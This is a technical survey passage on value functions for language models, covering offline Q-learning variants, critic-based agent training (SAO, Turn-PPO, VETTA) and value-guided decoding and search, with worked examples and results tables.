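Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, argue that ILQL wastes much of what a pretrained model has learned, because its Q head starts from random weights. Q-SFT stores action values in the token probabilities instead. It requires total rewards between 0 and 1 and keeps the cross-entropy loss of ordinary fine-tuning. Each logged token gets a weight equal to its estimated action value, and the rest of the weight is spread evenly over the other tokens. The trained probabilities are then approximately

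p(a | s) ≈ Q(s, a) π_β(a | s)

In the original A/B example, A gets probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and B gets 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.45. Dividing p by π_β recovers the action values, so the target for the previous token is r + γ maxₐ p(a | s′) / π_β(a | s′).

This division is unreliable for rare tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token outside A and B gets about 0.000014. If π_β gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the ratio is 14, although no true value can exceed 1. The maximum therefore makes sense only over tokens that are well represented in the logs.

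For generation, Q-SFT multiplies π_β by exp(w p). Using p instead of the ratio p/π_β makes the method cautious about tokens that are rare in the logs. For example, a token with an action value of 0.9 that appears 10 percent of the time counts as only 0.09. Hong and colleagues prove that, with exact targets, p lies between π_β Q* and Q* for any token whose optimal value Q* is not negligible.

They compared the methods on several games and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Higher scores are better throughout, and the last column shows the average of the success rates on six types of task.

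| Method | Chess | Wordle | Twenty Questions | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.11 | −3.81 | −17.3 | 13.7% |
| ILQL | 0.09 | −2.08 | −14.2 | 9.5% |
| Q-SFT | 0.15 | −2.11 | −13.1 | 22.0% |

ILQL matched Q-SFT on Wordle, where both started from random weights, but did worse than imitation learning on ALFWorld, where training started from a pretrained vision-language model. These results support the explanation that ILQL loses some of the benefit of pretraining, although Q-SFT still did better on chess, where training also started from random weights.

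Some later work avoids Q-learning on stored text. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) trains code models offline with policy gradients, because generation from a value head had proved unstable and the cause is hard to trace when the policy is only implicit. Other projects keep ILQL's losses but apply them to whole actions. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) learns one Q and one V per step, and *Best-of-Q* (2026) similarly trains a network to rank an agent's possible actions.

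### ArCHer: one value per message

*ArCHer* learns values for whole messages and trains the tokens within them by policy gradient. The two parts run together:

1. The policy talks to the environment, and the program stores every message, reward and reply, including those from earlier versions of the policy.
2. A Q network learns from the stored messages, with r + γV(s′) as its target.
3. The current policy writes new messages for stored histories, and a V network learns the average Q of these messages.
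4. The policy updates on its new messages. Every token in a message gets the weight Q(s, m) − V(s).

This design can reuse old data because Q(s, m) describes what follows a given message, whoever wrote it. The target uses the current policy's V, so it does not depend on how the older policy would have continued. The method also never has to find the best possible message, because V is an average.

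PPO discards its data after each update, so it needs far more interaction than ArCHer. In Twenty Questions, PPO took more than 100,000 samples to raise the average return just above −17, while ArCHer reached that level with fewer than 1,000. The paper bases its claim of a 100-fold gain in efficiency on this comparison. However, plain imitation scored −16.8 in the paper's offline test, so the 100-fold figure reflects early progress more than the data needed to train a strong player. These tests used GPT-2 for the policy, and PPO needed at least 1,024 games per update to improve steadily.

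Action values for single tokens did much worse. A token-level version of deep Q-learning never succeeded, and ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one task. The reason may be a larger error bound in the paper's theory. For messages of up to L tokens, the worst-case bound on the squared error of the advantages is γ√L times larger when the critic works on tokens than on whole messages, or 7.6 times larger with γ = 0.95 and L = 64. This factor arises because errors build up as the critic bootstraps from token to token, so it does not apply to a critic trained on observed returns.

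ArCHer can also learn offline. It scored −14.1 in Twenty Questions with an expectile for V and a policy trained on advantage-weighted messages. Replacing the expectile with an average gave −14.5, and imitating only the best games gave −15.4. The expectile added little, as in ILQL's dialogue test. How the policy used the values mattered much more, since an ordinary policy gradient with the same expectile critic scored −20, the worst possible result.

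### Digi-Q: action values for controlling a phone

*Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied message-level Q-learning to operating Android phones. The model receives a screenshot and writes a command, such as a click at given coordinates. Pages that fail to load and pop-ups make a command's effect unpredictable. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, evaluates whether the task is complete.

A vision-language model's features describe the screen well but may contain little about the effect of a click. A Q head on top of them can then predict the same value for every action, which makes it a state-value function. Bai and colleagues therefore first train the model to predict whether an action will noticeably change the screen. They then freeze the model and train only a small Q head, about 1 percent of the parameters, on bootstrapped targets from the logs.

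To improve the policy, the program samples 16 commands for each logged screen and scores them with Q. The policy learns to imitate the highest-scoring command if its advantage is positive. DigiRL, the strongest earlier method, uses only state values, so it can learn only from commands that were carried out.

| Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful attempts, offline | 54.5% | 43.8% |
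| DigiRL, offline | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q, offline | 71.2% | 58.0% |
| DigiRL, with live practice | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q, trained on logs of 1,008 general attempts and 1,296 shopping attempts, came close to the scores of a method that could practise on live devices. Each score covers 96 test instructions and is averaged over three training runs.

Both the features and the training targets mattered. On web shopping, success fell from 58.0 to 31.9 percent without the first training stage and to 37.5 percent with Monte Carlo targets. For long reasoning, VC-PPO and BPCO found the opposite about targets: observed returns trained the critic better than bootstrapping. Several differences favour bootstrapping here. The logged returns come from a policy that succeeded only 25 percent of the time, an episode has far fewer commands than a long solution has tokens, and separate attempts often reach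 nearly identical screens, so their data can be combined.

Good action values were not enough. With the same Q network, a policy gradient reached 37.5 percent, and training on advantage-weighted logged commands reached only 19.4 percent, below the original policy's score.

### SAO: one attempt per task

Agents that learn from live interaction can use a state-value critic, as in ordinary PPO. Their attempts vary greatly in length, and asynchronous training lets the policy learn from each one as soon as it finishes instead of waiting for a full batch. Group baselines work poorly with asynchronous training because the policy changes while the slowest attempt in a group is still running.

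*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) introduces SAO, a method that samples one attempt per task and relies on a critic for the baseline. Developers used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

The policy may change several times during one attempt, so the program records each token's probability when the model writes it. The update later compares this with the token's current probability and drops the token if the ratio of the two falls outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments. Unlike PPO's clipping, this rule ignores the sign of the advantage.

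The advantages come from GAE with VAPO's length-adaptive λ, modified to skip tool output. At the last token of a message, the one-step error is

δ = r + γV(start of the next message) − V(before the last token)

The critic therefore needs no predictions inside the tool's text. This removes only part of the environment's randomness, although Hou and colleagues write that it filters the randomness out. The prediction at the start of the next message depends on the reply, so a lucky reply still raises δ. The question in the earlier example has a true advantage of +0.10 but would get credit for +0.40 after a helpful reply. A prediction made after the message but before the reply would separate the effect of the message from the luck of the reply.

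Most of SAO's other changes aim to give the critic better predictions:

- The critic gets two updates for each policy update, so that it can keep up with the changing policy.
- Its attention layers stay frozen during reinforcement learning because they caused very large gradients. Only the other layers learn.
- Before policy training starts, the critic learns from a large set of attempts with known outcomes.

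The fairest comparison is with a version of GRPO that uses the same clipping rule. Both methods trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could use Python for the mathematics problems. In SWE-Bench Verified, an agent must fix real software bugs.

| Test | GRPO, same clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0% | 74.0% |
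| SWE-Bench Verified | 27.0% | 29.8% |

SAO's lead is 3 to 4 points on each test. Both methods used 128 attempts per update, but GRPO spent them on 16 tasks and SAO on 128, so greater variety may account for some of the difference. It cannot account for all of it if the critic is poor, as the ablations show:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
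| Attention layers also trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Average of the task's last eight rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

The last version kept the variety of tasks but scored about the same as the model did before reinforcement learning. The evidence for freezing attention is uneven, with a gain of 6.7 points on one test and 0.3 on the other.

A critic can also adapt when the reward changes. In a simulated writing task, Hou and colleagues switched the preferred style twice during training. SAO recovered faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still included rewards for the old style.

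### Li2SAO: starting without a pretrained critic

Hou and colleagues have not released their pretrained critic or their method of building its training data. In October 2026, Bai, Wang and colleagues reproduced SAO in *Li2SAO* without pretraining the critic, using Qwen3-4B. When policy training began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on plain mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python tool. It reached zero at about step 30 and step 36, respectively.

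The method starts with groups of responses and switches to single attempts later. At first, the policy generates eight responses per prompt and learns from GRPO's advantages. The critic uses the same responses to learn R − R̄, the reward minus the group's average. Subtracting the average prevents the critic from reducing its error just by recognizing easy prompts. The critic trains only on tokens after a response has diverged from those with a different outcome, and an extra loss trains it to rank successful responses above failed ones.

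The switch happens once the critic explains more than 20 percent of the variance in R − R̄ and ranks more than 65 percent of pairs correctly for ten steps in a row. It cannot happen before step 60 and must happen by step 150. From then on, the policy samples one response per prompt and uses GAE. The target also changes back to the full reward, so the critic still has to learn how difficult each prompt is.

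The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Method | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| SAO without value pretraining | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li2SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

Without value pretraining, SAO started slowly on both tasks and overtook GRPO only when the model used a tool. This fits the idea that a critic is more useful when an attempt contains several separate decisions. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic, but that doesn't fully explain the results on plain mathematics. There, SAO fell behind only after about step 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive, and it was still 11 points behind at step 200.

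Li2SAO's early lead over GRPO is also surprising, since Li2SAO used GRPO's advantages for at least 60 of the first 100 steps. During that time it handled outdated tokens with SAO's clipping rule, which may explain part of the lead. All these results come from one small model and one set of training problems.

### Values for tokens or for messages

SAO's critic predicts a value at every token, which Hou and colleagues found worked better than predicting one value per conversation turn. After 400 training steps, the token-level version scored 89.8 percent on AIME 2025 and 66.8 percent on BeyondAIME, while the better of two turn-level versions scored 87.3 and 62.8 percent. They attribute the difference to the finer training signal that token-level values give both networks.

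Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Turn-PPO*. They argue that token-level critics have to learn two very different kinds of transition, because the text grows by one token within a message and by a whole block when a reply arrives. Their method, turn-PPO, predicts one value before each message and gives every token in the message the same advantage. They tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives average rewards.

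| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

SAO's step-level experiment is weak evidence against turn-PPO or ArCHer, whose baselines come from before the message. In SAO's step-level versions, a step's value is either the average of the predictions at its tokens or the prediction at its last token. Both depend on the message being judged, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action. Suppose a message raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.80. A baseline from before the message gives it an average advantage of +0.30. An exact prediction at the end of the message is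 already 0.80, so the average advantage is zero, as it would be for a harmful message. Real critics change their predictions less within a message, which may be why these versions still learned something.

A difference in bootstrapping may also explain Turn-PPO's advantage over token-level PPO. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 for messages but had to keep both at 1 for tokens, because lower values would have made the final reward fade over long responses, a problem reported in the VC-PPO paper. SAO's length-adaptive λ allows some bootstrapping over tokens without this problem. The tasks also differ, since SAO's messages contain long reasoning in which one step can be wrong, while a WebShop message may contain little more than a search or a click.

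The two kinds of value can also work together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs, one for messages and one for tokens. The advantage of token j in message k is

Âₖⱼ = Âₖ(message) + α [ Âₖⱼ(token) − average of Âₖ(token) over the message ]

The first term sets the credit for the whole message, and the second moves credit between its tokens. For example, take α = 1, a message advantage of +0.10 and three tokens with advantages of +0.05, −0.15 and +0.25. The token advantages average +0.05, so the final advantages are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.30.

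VETTA bootstraps between messages, with λ and γ at 0.95, but uses observed returns for tokens, with both at 1. Using observed returns keeps errors from accumulating from token to token, a problem described in ArCHer's theory. On ALFWorld and WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with message-level and token-level advantages combined than with either alone. The token-level method in this comparison skipped tool output, as SAO does.

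Chen and colleagues also found that a critic with only the first two of the model's 28 layers led to higher success rates than a full-sized one and cut the time spent on the critic by about 90 percent. With this small critic, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 95.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 76.0 percent of WebShop tasks. The best balance between the two kinds of credit is still uncertain, because α ranged from 0.25 to 3 across tasks. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of the same trained models, so it does not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

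## Using values to guide decoding

Most of the methods so far use values to train a model. Values can also guide decoding, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The decoder can use them to reweight next-token probabilities, or it can generate several partial responses and keep those with the highest values. This adds computation to every response, but developers can change the goal without retraining the model.

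### Reweighting the next token

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, steered GPT-2 with a small network that reads a prefix and predicts whether the finished text will have a wanted property. The program multiplies each candidate token's probability by this prediction and rescales the results to sum to 1. Bayes' rule justifies the multiplication:

P(a | s, property) ∝ P(property | s + a) π_ref(a | s)

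The predictor estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired property, so it is a value function for a reward of 1 if the text has the property and 0 otherwise. It learns by the Monte Carlo approach, with every prefix of a labelled text as an input and the label of the whole text as the target. If its predictions were exact, the output would follow the original model's distribution conditioned on the text having the property.

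In one test, the program was given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and had to write the second. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Three predictors covered the three conditions, and the program multiplied their probabilities. It succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0 percent for the original GPT-2. In one couplet, the first line ended in "fear". After seven syllables of the second line, the program could have written "clear" at once, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable, a delay that a score for only the text so far would give no reason to choose.

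Later methods usually multiply by an exponential of the value, which works for any scale of reward:

π_guided(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) exp(w V(s + a))

The strength w plays the part of 1/β in the previous section. One step of decoding works as follows:

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities, and the program keeps the k most likely tokens.
2. The value network scores the prefix with each of the k tokens added.
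3. The program multiplies each token's probability by exp(wV), rescales and samples one token.

Here is one step with three candidates and w = 3. The last column shows FUDGE's rule, which multiplies by the value itself.

| Token | Model's probability | Value | Multiplier | Guided probability | FUDGE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.3 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.70 | 8.2 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
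| Third | 0.20 | 0.90 | 14.9 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The average value of the chosen token rises from 0.59 to 0.71 with the exponential rule and to 0.66 with FUDGE's rule. A larger w would raise the average more but move the text further from what the model would normally write.

Scoring k candidates takes k passes through the value network for each generated token. FUDGE scored 200 candidates, which was practical because its predictors were far smaller than GPT-2. With ten candidates and a value network as large as the model, each token takes 11 passes instead of one. A Q head would need only one extra pass.

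### Choosing among blocks

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) derives the exponential rule by trading off, at each token, the expected reward against the divergence from the original model. The value in its formula is the expected reward if the original model writes the rest of the text, so this is the method called CD in the comparison with Q♯.

They trained the value network in two ways. One repeats FUDGE's Monte Carlo targets. The other bootstraps, using the target

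Σₐ π_ref(a | s) V(s + a)

This is an average over the next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities, so the target does not depend on which token the training text contains. The text can come from any source, as long as the program can run the original model on it.

They also proposed using the values to choose between blocks of text. The model writes K alternative blocks of M tokens, the program keeps the block with the highest value, and the process repeats from there. This resembles best-of-K, which writes K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, but a user sees the first words after M tokens instead of waiting for K complete responses. Choosing repeatedly also covers more combinations. With six candidates for each of three blocks, the program selects from 6³ = 216 possible paths while writing only as much text as six responses.

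The method worked best when the reward was response length. With the bootstrapped network, six candidates per block gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. The divergence bound that Mudgal and colleagues use helps explain this. The bound is log K − (K − 1)/K for each choice among K candidates, which is 0.96 for K = 6 and 2.93 for K = 50, so three choices among six candidates can produce about as much divergence as one choice among 50.

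Length is an easy test because its score contains no noise. On helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing among blocks clearly beat reweighting single tokens, but it did not match best-of-K there or on summaries. The value networks were inaccurate here, picking the response that people preferred 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model. Larger blocks gave better results, up to the limit of 32 tokens. A larger block means fewer choices, each between texts that differ more, so an error in the value is less likely to decide the outcome.

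### Retraining the value on guided text

Another weakness of training a value network on the original model's text is that guidance changes the text, so the network must evaluate prefixes that the original model rarely writes. The network's training targets also become outdated, because they assume that the original model finishes the text without guidance.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by repeating the training. The original model writes four responses to each prompt, and the value network learns to predict their rewards from every prefix. The network then guides the model as it writes four new responses to each prompt, and the network is trained again, while the model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

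The comparison of value networks uses a block-wise beam search, which keeps B partial responses, generates B new blocks after each, and retains the best B of the resulting B² candidates. The table shows the average reward. VAS, another guided-decoding method, trains its network on text from the original model, with partly bootstrapped targets.

| Value network | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
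| FUDGE | 4.05 | About 2.7 |
| VAS | 4.15 | About 2.7 |
| Four responses per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| The same, two rounds | 4.30 | 3.1 |

The second round accounts for most of the gain on dialogue but little of the gain on summaries, which were limited to 64 tokens. A third round raised the dialogue score only to 3.15. GPT-4 preferred the guided dialogue responses to the original model's 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for a model trained with DPO. Each round needs new responses and more training, which removes part of the saving that makes guided decoding attractive.

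To reduce decoding time, Liu and colleagues also tried applying the values only at every second or fourth token. The rewards were at least as high as with guidance at every token. Guiding every token took 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as guiding every fourth.

### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

If guidance can skip most tokens at no cost in quality, a program could save it for the tokens that matter. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared several rules for choosing them: random positions, the first tokens of the response, long-range attention and high entropy. Entropy was the best guide in nearly every setting. Their program computes

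E = −Σₐ π_ref(a | s) log π_ref(a | s)

and applies the value network only where E exceeds a threshold, which worked best at around 1. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 and three have 1.10, so guidance begins roughly where the model has three plausible choices.

The table compares base models without guidance, with guidance at every token and with guidance at uncertain tokens. The last column shows the developers' own post-trained versions. The scores come from a reward model that was not used in training, and higher is better.

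| Model and test | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.7 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 2.4 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
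| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | −12.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 11.1 |

Reweighting only the tokens the model was unsure about barely hurt results on harmful requests and improved the Qwen models on general instructions. A model that is nearly certain of the next token is usually right, so reweighting it with a noisy value estimate can do more harm than good. Even with reweighting, the Llama base model stayed far behind its post-trained version on general instructions. It often repeats itself or copies the prompt, and reweighting can only choose among the base model's own candidate tokens.

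Hu and colleagues also changed how the value network learns. Instead of comparing every prediction with the final reward R, their loss compares only the average prediction in the response:

loss = (v̄ − R)²

Li and colleagues split the squared error into two parts when they studied flat critics. The new loss keeps the first part and omits the second, which penalizes variation within a response. With guidance at every token, the new loss raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on general instructions from 3.1 to 5.5 on a sample of 100 prompts. When the researchers inserted a nonsense phrase in the middle of a response, the new network's predictions fell much more sharply at that point than the old network's.

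However, the outputs are no longer strictly values. A flexible enough network could reach zero loss with any predictions at the early tokens, as long as the last prediction made the average correct. The loss does not require the useful variation in these predictions, so that variation comes from how the network generalizes.

The same experiment shows why guidance needs a network trained on partial text. When a reward model scored the unfinished responses instead, the result on general instructions fell from 1.8 without guidance to −9.6.

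### Searching ahead with a leftover critic

Reweighting evaluates only one token ahead, whereas a tree search evaluates longer continuations before choosing a token. Such a search needs a value network, and PPO already trains one, the critic, which developers usually discard after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the critic and used it in Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to choose its moves.

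Before writing each token, their program, PPO-MCTS, runs a number of simulations, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current prefix, follow the most promising branch of the tree until reaching a prefix that the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Add the policy's k most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. Evaluate the prefix with the critic, or with the actual reward if the text is complete.
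4. Update the average values and visit counts on the path back to the start.

The most promising branch is the one with the highest

Q(s, a) + c π(a | s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s + a))

where N counts visits and c sets how strongly the search explores. In one example, the model has to give a negative opening, "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one …", a positive ending. The policy prefers "bad". Suppose that c = 1 and the search has visited the current prefix nine times:

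| Next token | Policy's probability | Estimated Q | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.6 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.60 |
| "person" | 0.2 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.85 |
| Another token | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 |

The next simulation follows "person". The unvisited token ranks second because the formula favours branches with few visits. Its Q is an initial estimate copied from the critic's value for the current prefix. Starting Q at zero, as is usual, suppressed exploration because values under PPO can be in the tens. After the last simulation, the program picks a token according to the visit counts, so the most likely choices are tokens that kept scoring well as the search explored them further.

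With 50 simulations per token, the search produced a positive continuation 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for ordinary sampling from the same policy. For negative continuations, the figures were 91.1 and 65.3 percent. The benefit was much smaller on other tasks. For a helpful and harmless chatbot, the search raised the average reward from 1.72 to 1.75. The average was 1.70 when the search used the reward model's scores for partial text instead of the critic, and 0.89 when the program sampled tokens by their values without a tree.

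People judged the search's positive continuations more fluent than the policy's but its negative ones less fluent, and both kinds strayed further from the topic. By a simple count, the search takes 100 times as much compute as ordinary decoding, because it runs 50 simulations for each token and each simulation runs the policy and the critic once. Reusing part of the tree for the next token reduces the compute needed.

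### Choosing an agent's next action

Tree search is harder with agents, because the program would have to restore the environment before trying each branch. A simpler approach is to compare the possible actions before carrying out any of them. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a model propose N actions at every turn. A second language model read the history and the proposals, then picked one action to run. The second model was not trained as a value function, but it was used like one, to rank actions by their likely results.

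The evaluation ran two agents on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The figures for four and eight proposals are averages over two selector models, and the cost counts the tokens both models write.

| Agent | Proposals per turn | Success | Turns | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1× |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9× |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 35 | 5.6–6.3× |
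| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7× |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7× |

Attempts became much shorter, partly because the selectors rejected actions that only inspected files or repeated a failed command. On 36 hard tasks, K2-Horizon got stuck in a loop in 10 percent of its attempts with four proposals, down from 24 percent.

Bhandari and colleagues show that the selection helps whenever the chosen actions have a positive advantage under the original agent's values, averaged over the situations that the guided agent reaches. With no discount, the gain in success equals the sum of these advantages over an attempt. K2-Horizon gained 4.6 percentage points over about 41 turns, so the average advantage of a chosen action was only about 0.001. A selector can therefore help even if its choices are only slightly better than chance, but a small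 consistent bias in the wrong direction would be enough to cancel the gain.

These results do not show that the method is a good use of computation. Both selectors were stronger than the agents they guided. One of them, Kimi-K3, solves about 88 percent of these tasks on its own with different agent software, so a developer who can run it at every turn might get better results by using it as the agent. The results also compare the method with a single attempt, not with several complete attempts that use the same total computation. However, choosing among complete attempts requires a separate copy of the environment for each attempt, and an agent working on a user's computer has only one copy.

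### Comparisons at equal computation

The table shows how many passes each method makes through the two networks per token of the final response, assuming both networks read one token per pass.

| Method | Language model | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 0 |
| Ten candidates, at every token | 1 | 10 |
| Ten candidates, at 20 percent of tokens | 1 | 2 |
| Best of six blocks | 6 | 6 |
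| Best of eight responses | 8 | 8 |
| Tree search with 50 simulations | 50 | 50 |

A value network can read a finished block or response faster than a language model can write it, because the network processes the tokens in parallel while the model must generate them one after another.

Hu and colleagues found that guiding about 20 percent of tokens matched choosing the best of eight responses in most settings. They report that guidance takes twice the computation of ordinary decoding, while best-of-eight takes eight times, a fourfold saving. Counting the model's own pass, guidance takes three passes to best-of-eight's eight, so the saving is closer to 2.7-fold, excluding the quick scoring of the finished responses. At matched quality, combining guidance with best-of-N cut sampling time by factors of 5.5 to 18.9 on three models, but used about twice the memory.

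PPO-MCTS did far better than choosing the best of 50 responses, which produced positive continuations only 51.5 percent of the time, no better than a single sample. That figure is suspicious because if half of all continuations succeed, 50 of them will nearly always include a success, so the selection must have failed to find it. Liu and colleagues selected the response with the critic, which is trained to predict the reward still to come from an unfinished text, whereas the tree search used the actual reward whenever it reached the end of a text.

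Hu and colleagues also ranked finished responses with their value network. The reward model can score a finished response directly, so it would be a more natural choice and would probably make best-of-N stronger. The results from Controlled Decoding support this. Its best-of-K used the reward itself, and choosing among blocks did worse on helpfulness and summaries, though the two methods tied on helpfulness when each used four candidates and the same DPO-trained model. Choosing among blocks beat best-of-K at equal budgets only when the reward was length.

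Majority voting is the other standard comparison for problems with a short answer. The program samples many solutions and returns the most common answer, so it needs no value network and uses all its computation to generate solutions. Majority voting is hard to beat with a mediocre scorer. It outperformed every process reward model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but it did not outperform the one that Lightman and colleagues trained in separate work.

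Voting fails when a model's most common answer is wrong, but a value network can still favor a less common answer that is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and one wrong answer 45 percent of the time. Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, even though there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of eight solutions is right. Value-guided search for long mathematical reasoning, from Kaiwen Wang, Jin Zhou and colleagues, aims to address this problem by training a critic on the model's own solutions and using it to choose among continuations while a solution is still in progress.

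### How guidance goes wrong

Small errors can grow over a long response. Take FUDGE's rule with an estimated value V̂ at each prefix, and let V̄(s) be the average of V̂ over the next token. Multiplying the guided probabilities of all the tokens in a response y gives

π_guided(y) = π_ref(y) · V̂(y)/V̂(prompt) · Πₜ V̂(sₜ)/V̄(sₜ)

The first two factors give the intended result, which is the original model's probability adjusted for the quality of the finished response. The product on the right is the error. If the values are exact, every factor in it is 1, because the value of a prefix equals the average value one token later. Independent errors of 1 percent in each factor mostly cancel and change the probability of a 1,000-token response by roughly a third. Consistent errors compound, so if a style of writing gains 2 percent at every token, a 500-token response in that style becomes about 20,000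 times too likely.

The rescaling at each step makes this worse by hiding dead ends. If every candidate has a value of 0.05, the program assigns the same probabilities as it would if every value were 0.95, so it continues writing even though the low values show that an earlier choice was a mistake.

Search also brings back the overestimation that affects Q-learning, because it keeps the text with the highest estimate. Suppose the true values of six candidate blocks vary with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the errors in their estimates with a standard deviation of 0.10, both normally distributed. The chosen block will appear to be 0.14 better than average but will be only 0.03 better. Adding candidates still helps in this example, but it can do harm if the network makes rare, large errors, since a wider search is more likely to find them.

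Experiments show the same pattern when guidance is too strong. On summaries, the reward under FUDGE, VAS and direct use of a reward model began to fall once the KL divergence from the original model passed 0.4. The iteratively retrained network kept improving, reaching a reward of about 3.5 at a divergence of 0.8. Hu and colleagues found that raising w while guiding every token could make responses to general instructions much worse, and that guiding fewer tokens allowed a larger w.

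A value learned for one model may also be wrong for another, though this has mattered less than one might expect when the goal is helpfulness or safety. Mudgal and colleagues applied a value network to larger models without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as best-of-K. In the experiments with iterative retraining, a network trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's responses helped models with 1 and 8 billion parameters about as much as it helped the original model.

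One value network guided a model it was not trained for better than that model's own network did. Guiding a safety-trained Llama 3 with its own value network raised its rate of safe answers to adversarial requests from 92.9 to 96.1 percent, while a network trained on an uncensored version's responses raised it to 97.5 percent. The test had only 200 prompts, so this small difference may be due to chance. The uncensored model also benefited more from its own network, which was probably trained on more unsafe responses.

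Reasoning is likely to be less forgiving, because success there depends more on which model finishes the text.

### Backtracking

Letting the program delete tokens as well as add them could help it escape dead ends. Earlier methods used trained verifiers to guide backtracking, but developers had to set by hand when and how often to go back. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats backtracking as a sampling problem, using a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989. They used the walk to show that anyone who can approximately count the solutions to a constraint problem can also sample them almost uniformly. A value estimate is similar to an approximate count because it estimates how much of the probability across a prefix's continuations belongs to successful ones.

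Applied to text, the walk moves over the tree of prefixes. At prefix s, the program gives a weight to every possible move:

- Deleting the last token has weight V̂(s).
- Adding token a has weight π_ref(a | s) V̂(s + a).

The program then picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight, so the values determine how likely it is to backtrack. If V̂(s) is 0.60 but the possible next prefixes average 0.05, the program goes back with probability 0.60/0.65 = 0.92.

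This cancels the errors that build up in ordinary guidance. If all the weights at s are multiplied by the original model's probability of writing s, the move from s to s + a and the move back have the same weight, π_ref(s + a) V̂(s + a). For a walk with this symmetry, the long-run share of time at each prefix is proportional to the total weight of its moves. A finished response y has only one move, back to its last prefix, so its share is proportional to π_ref(y) V̂(y). If the final score is exact, the finished responses have the intended probabilities, whatever the errors at earlier prefixes.

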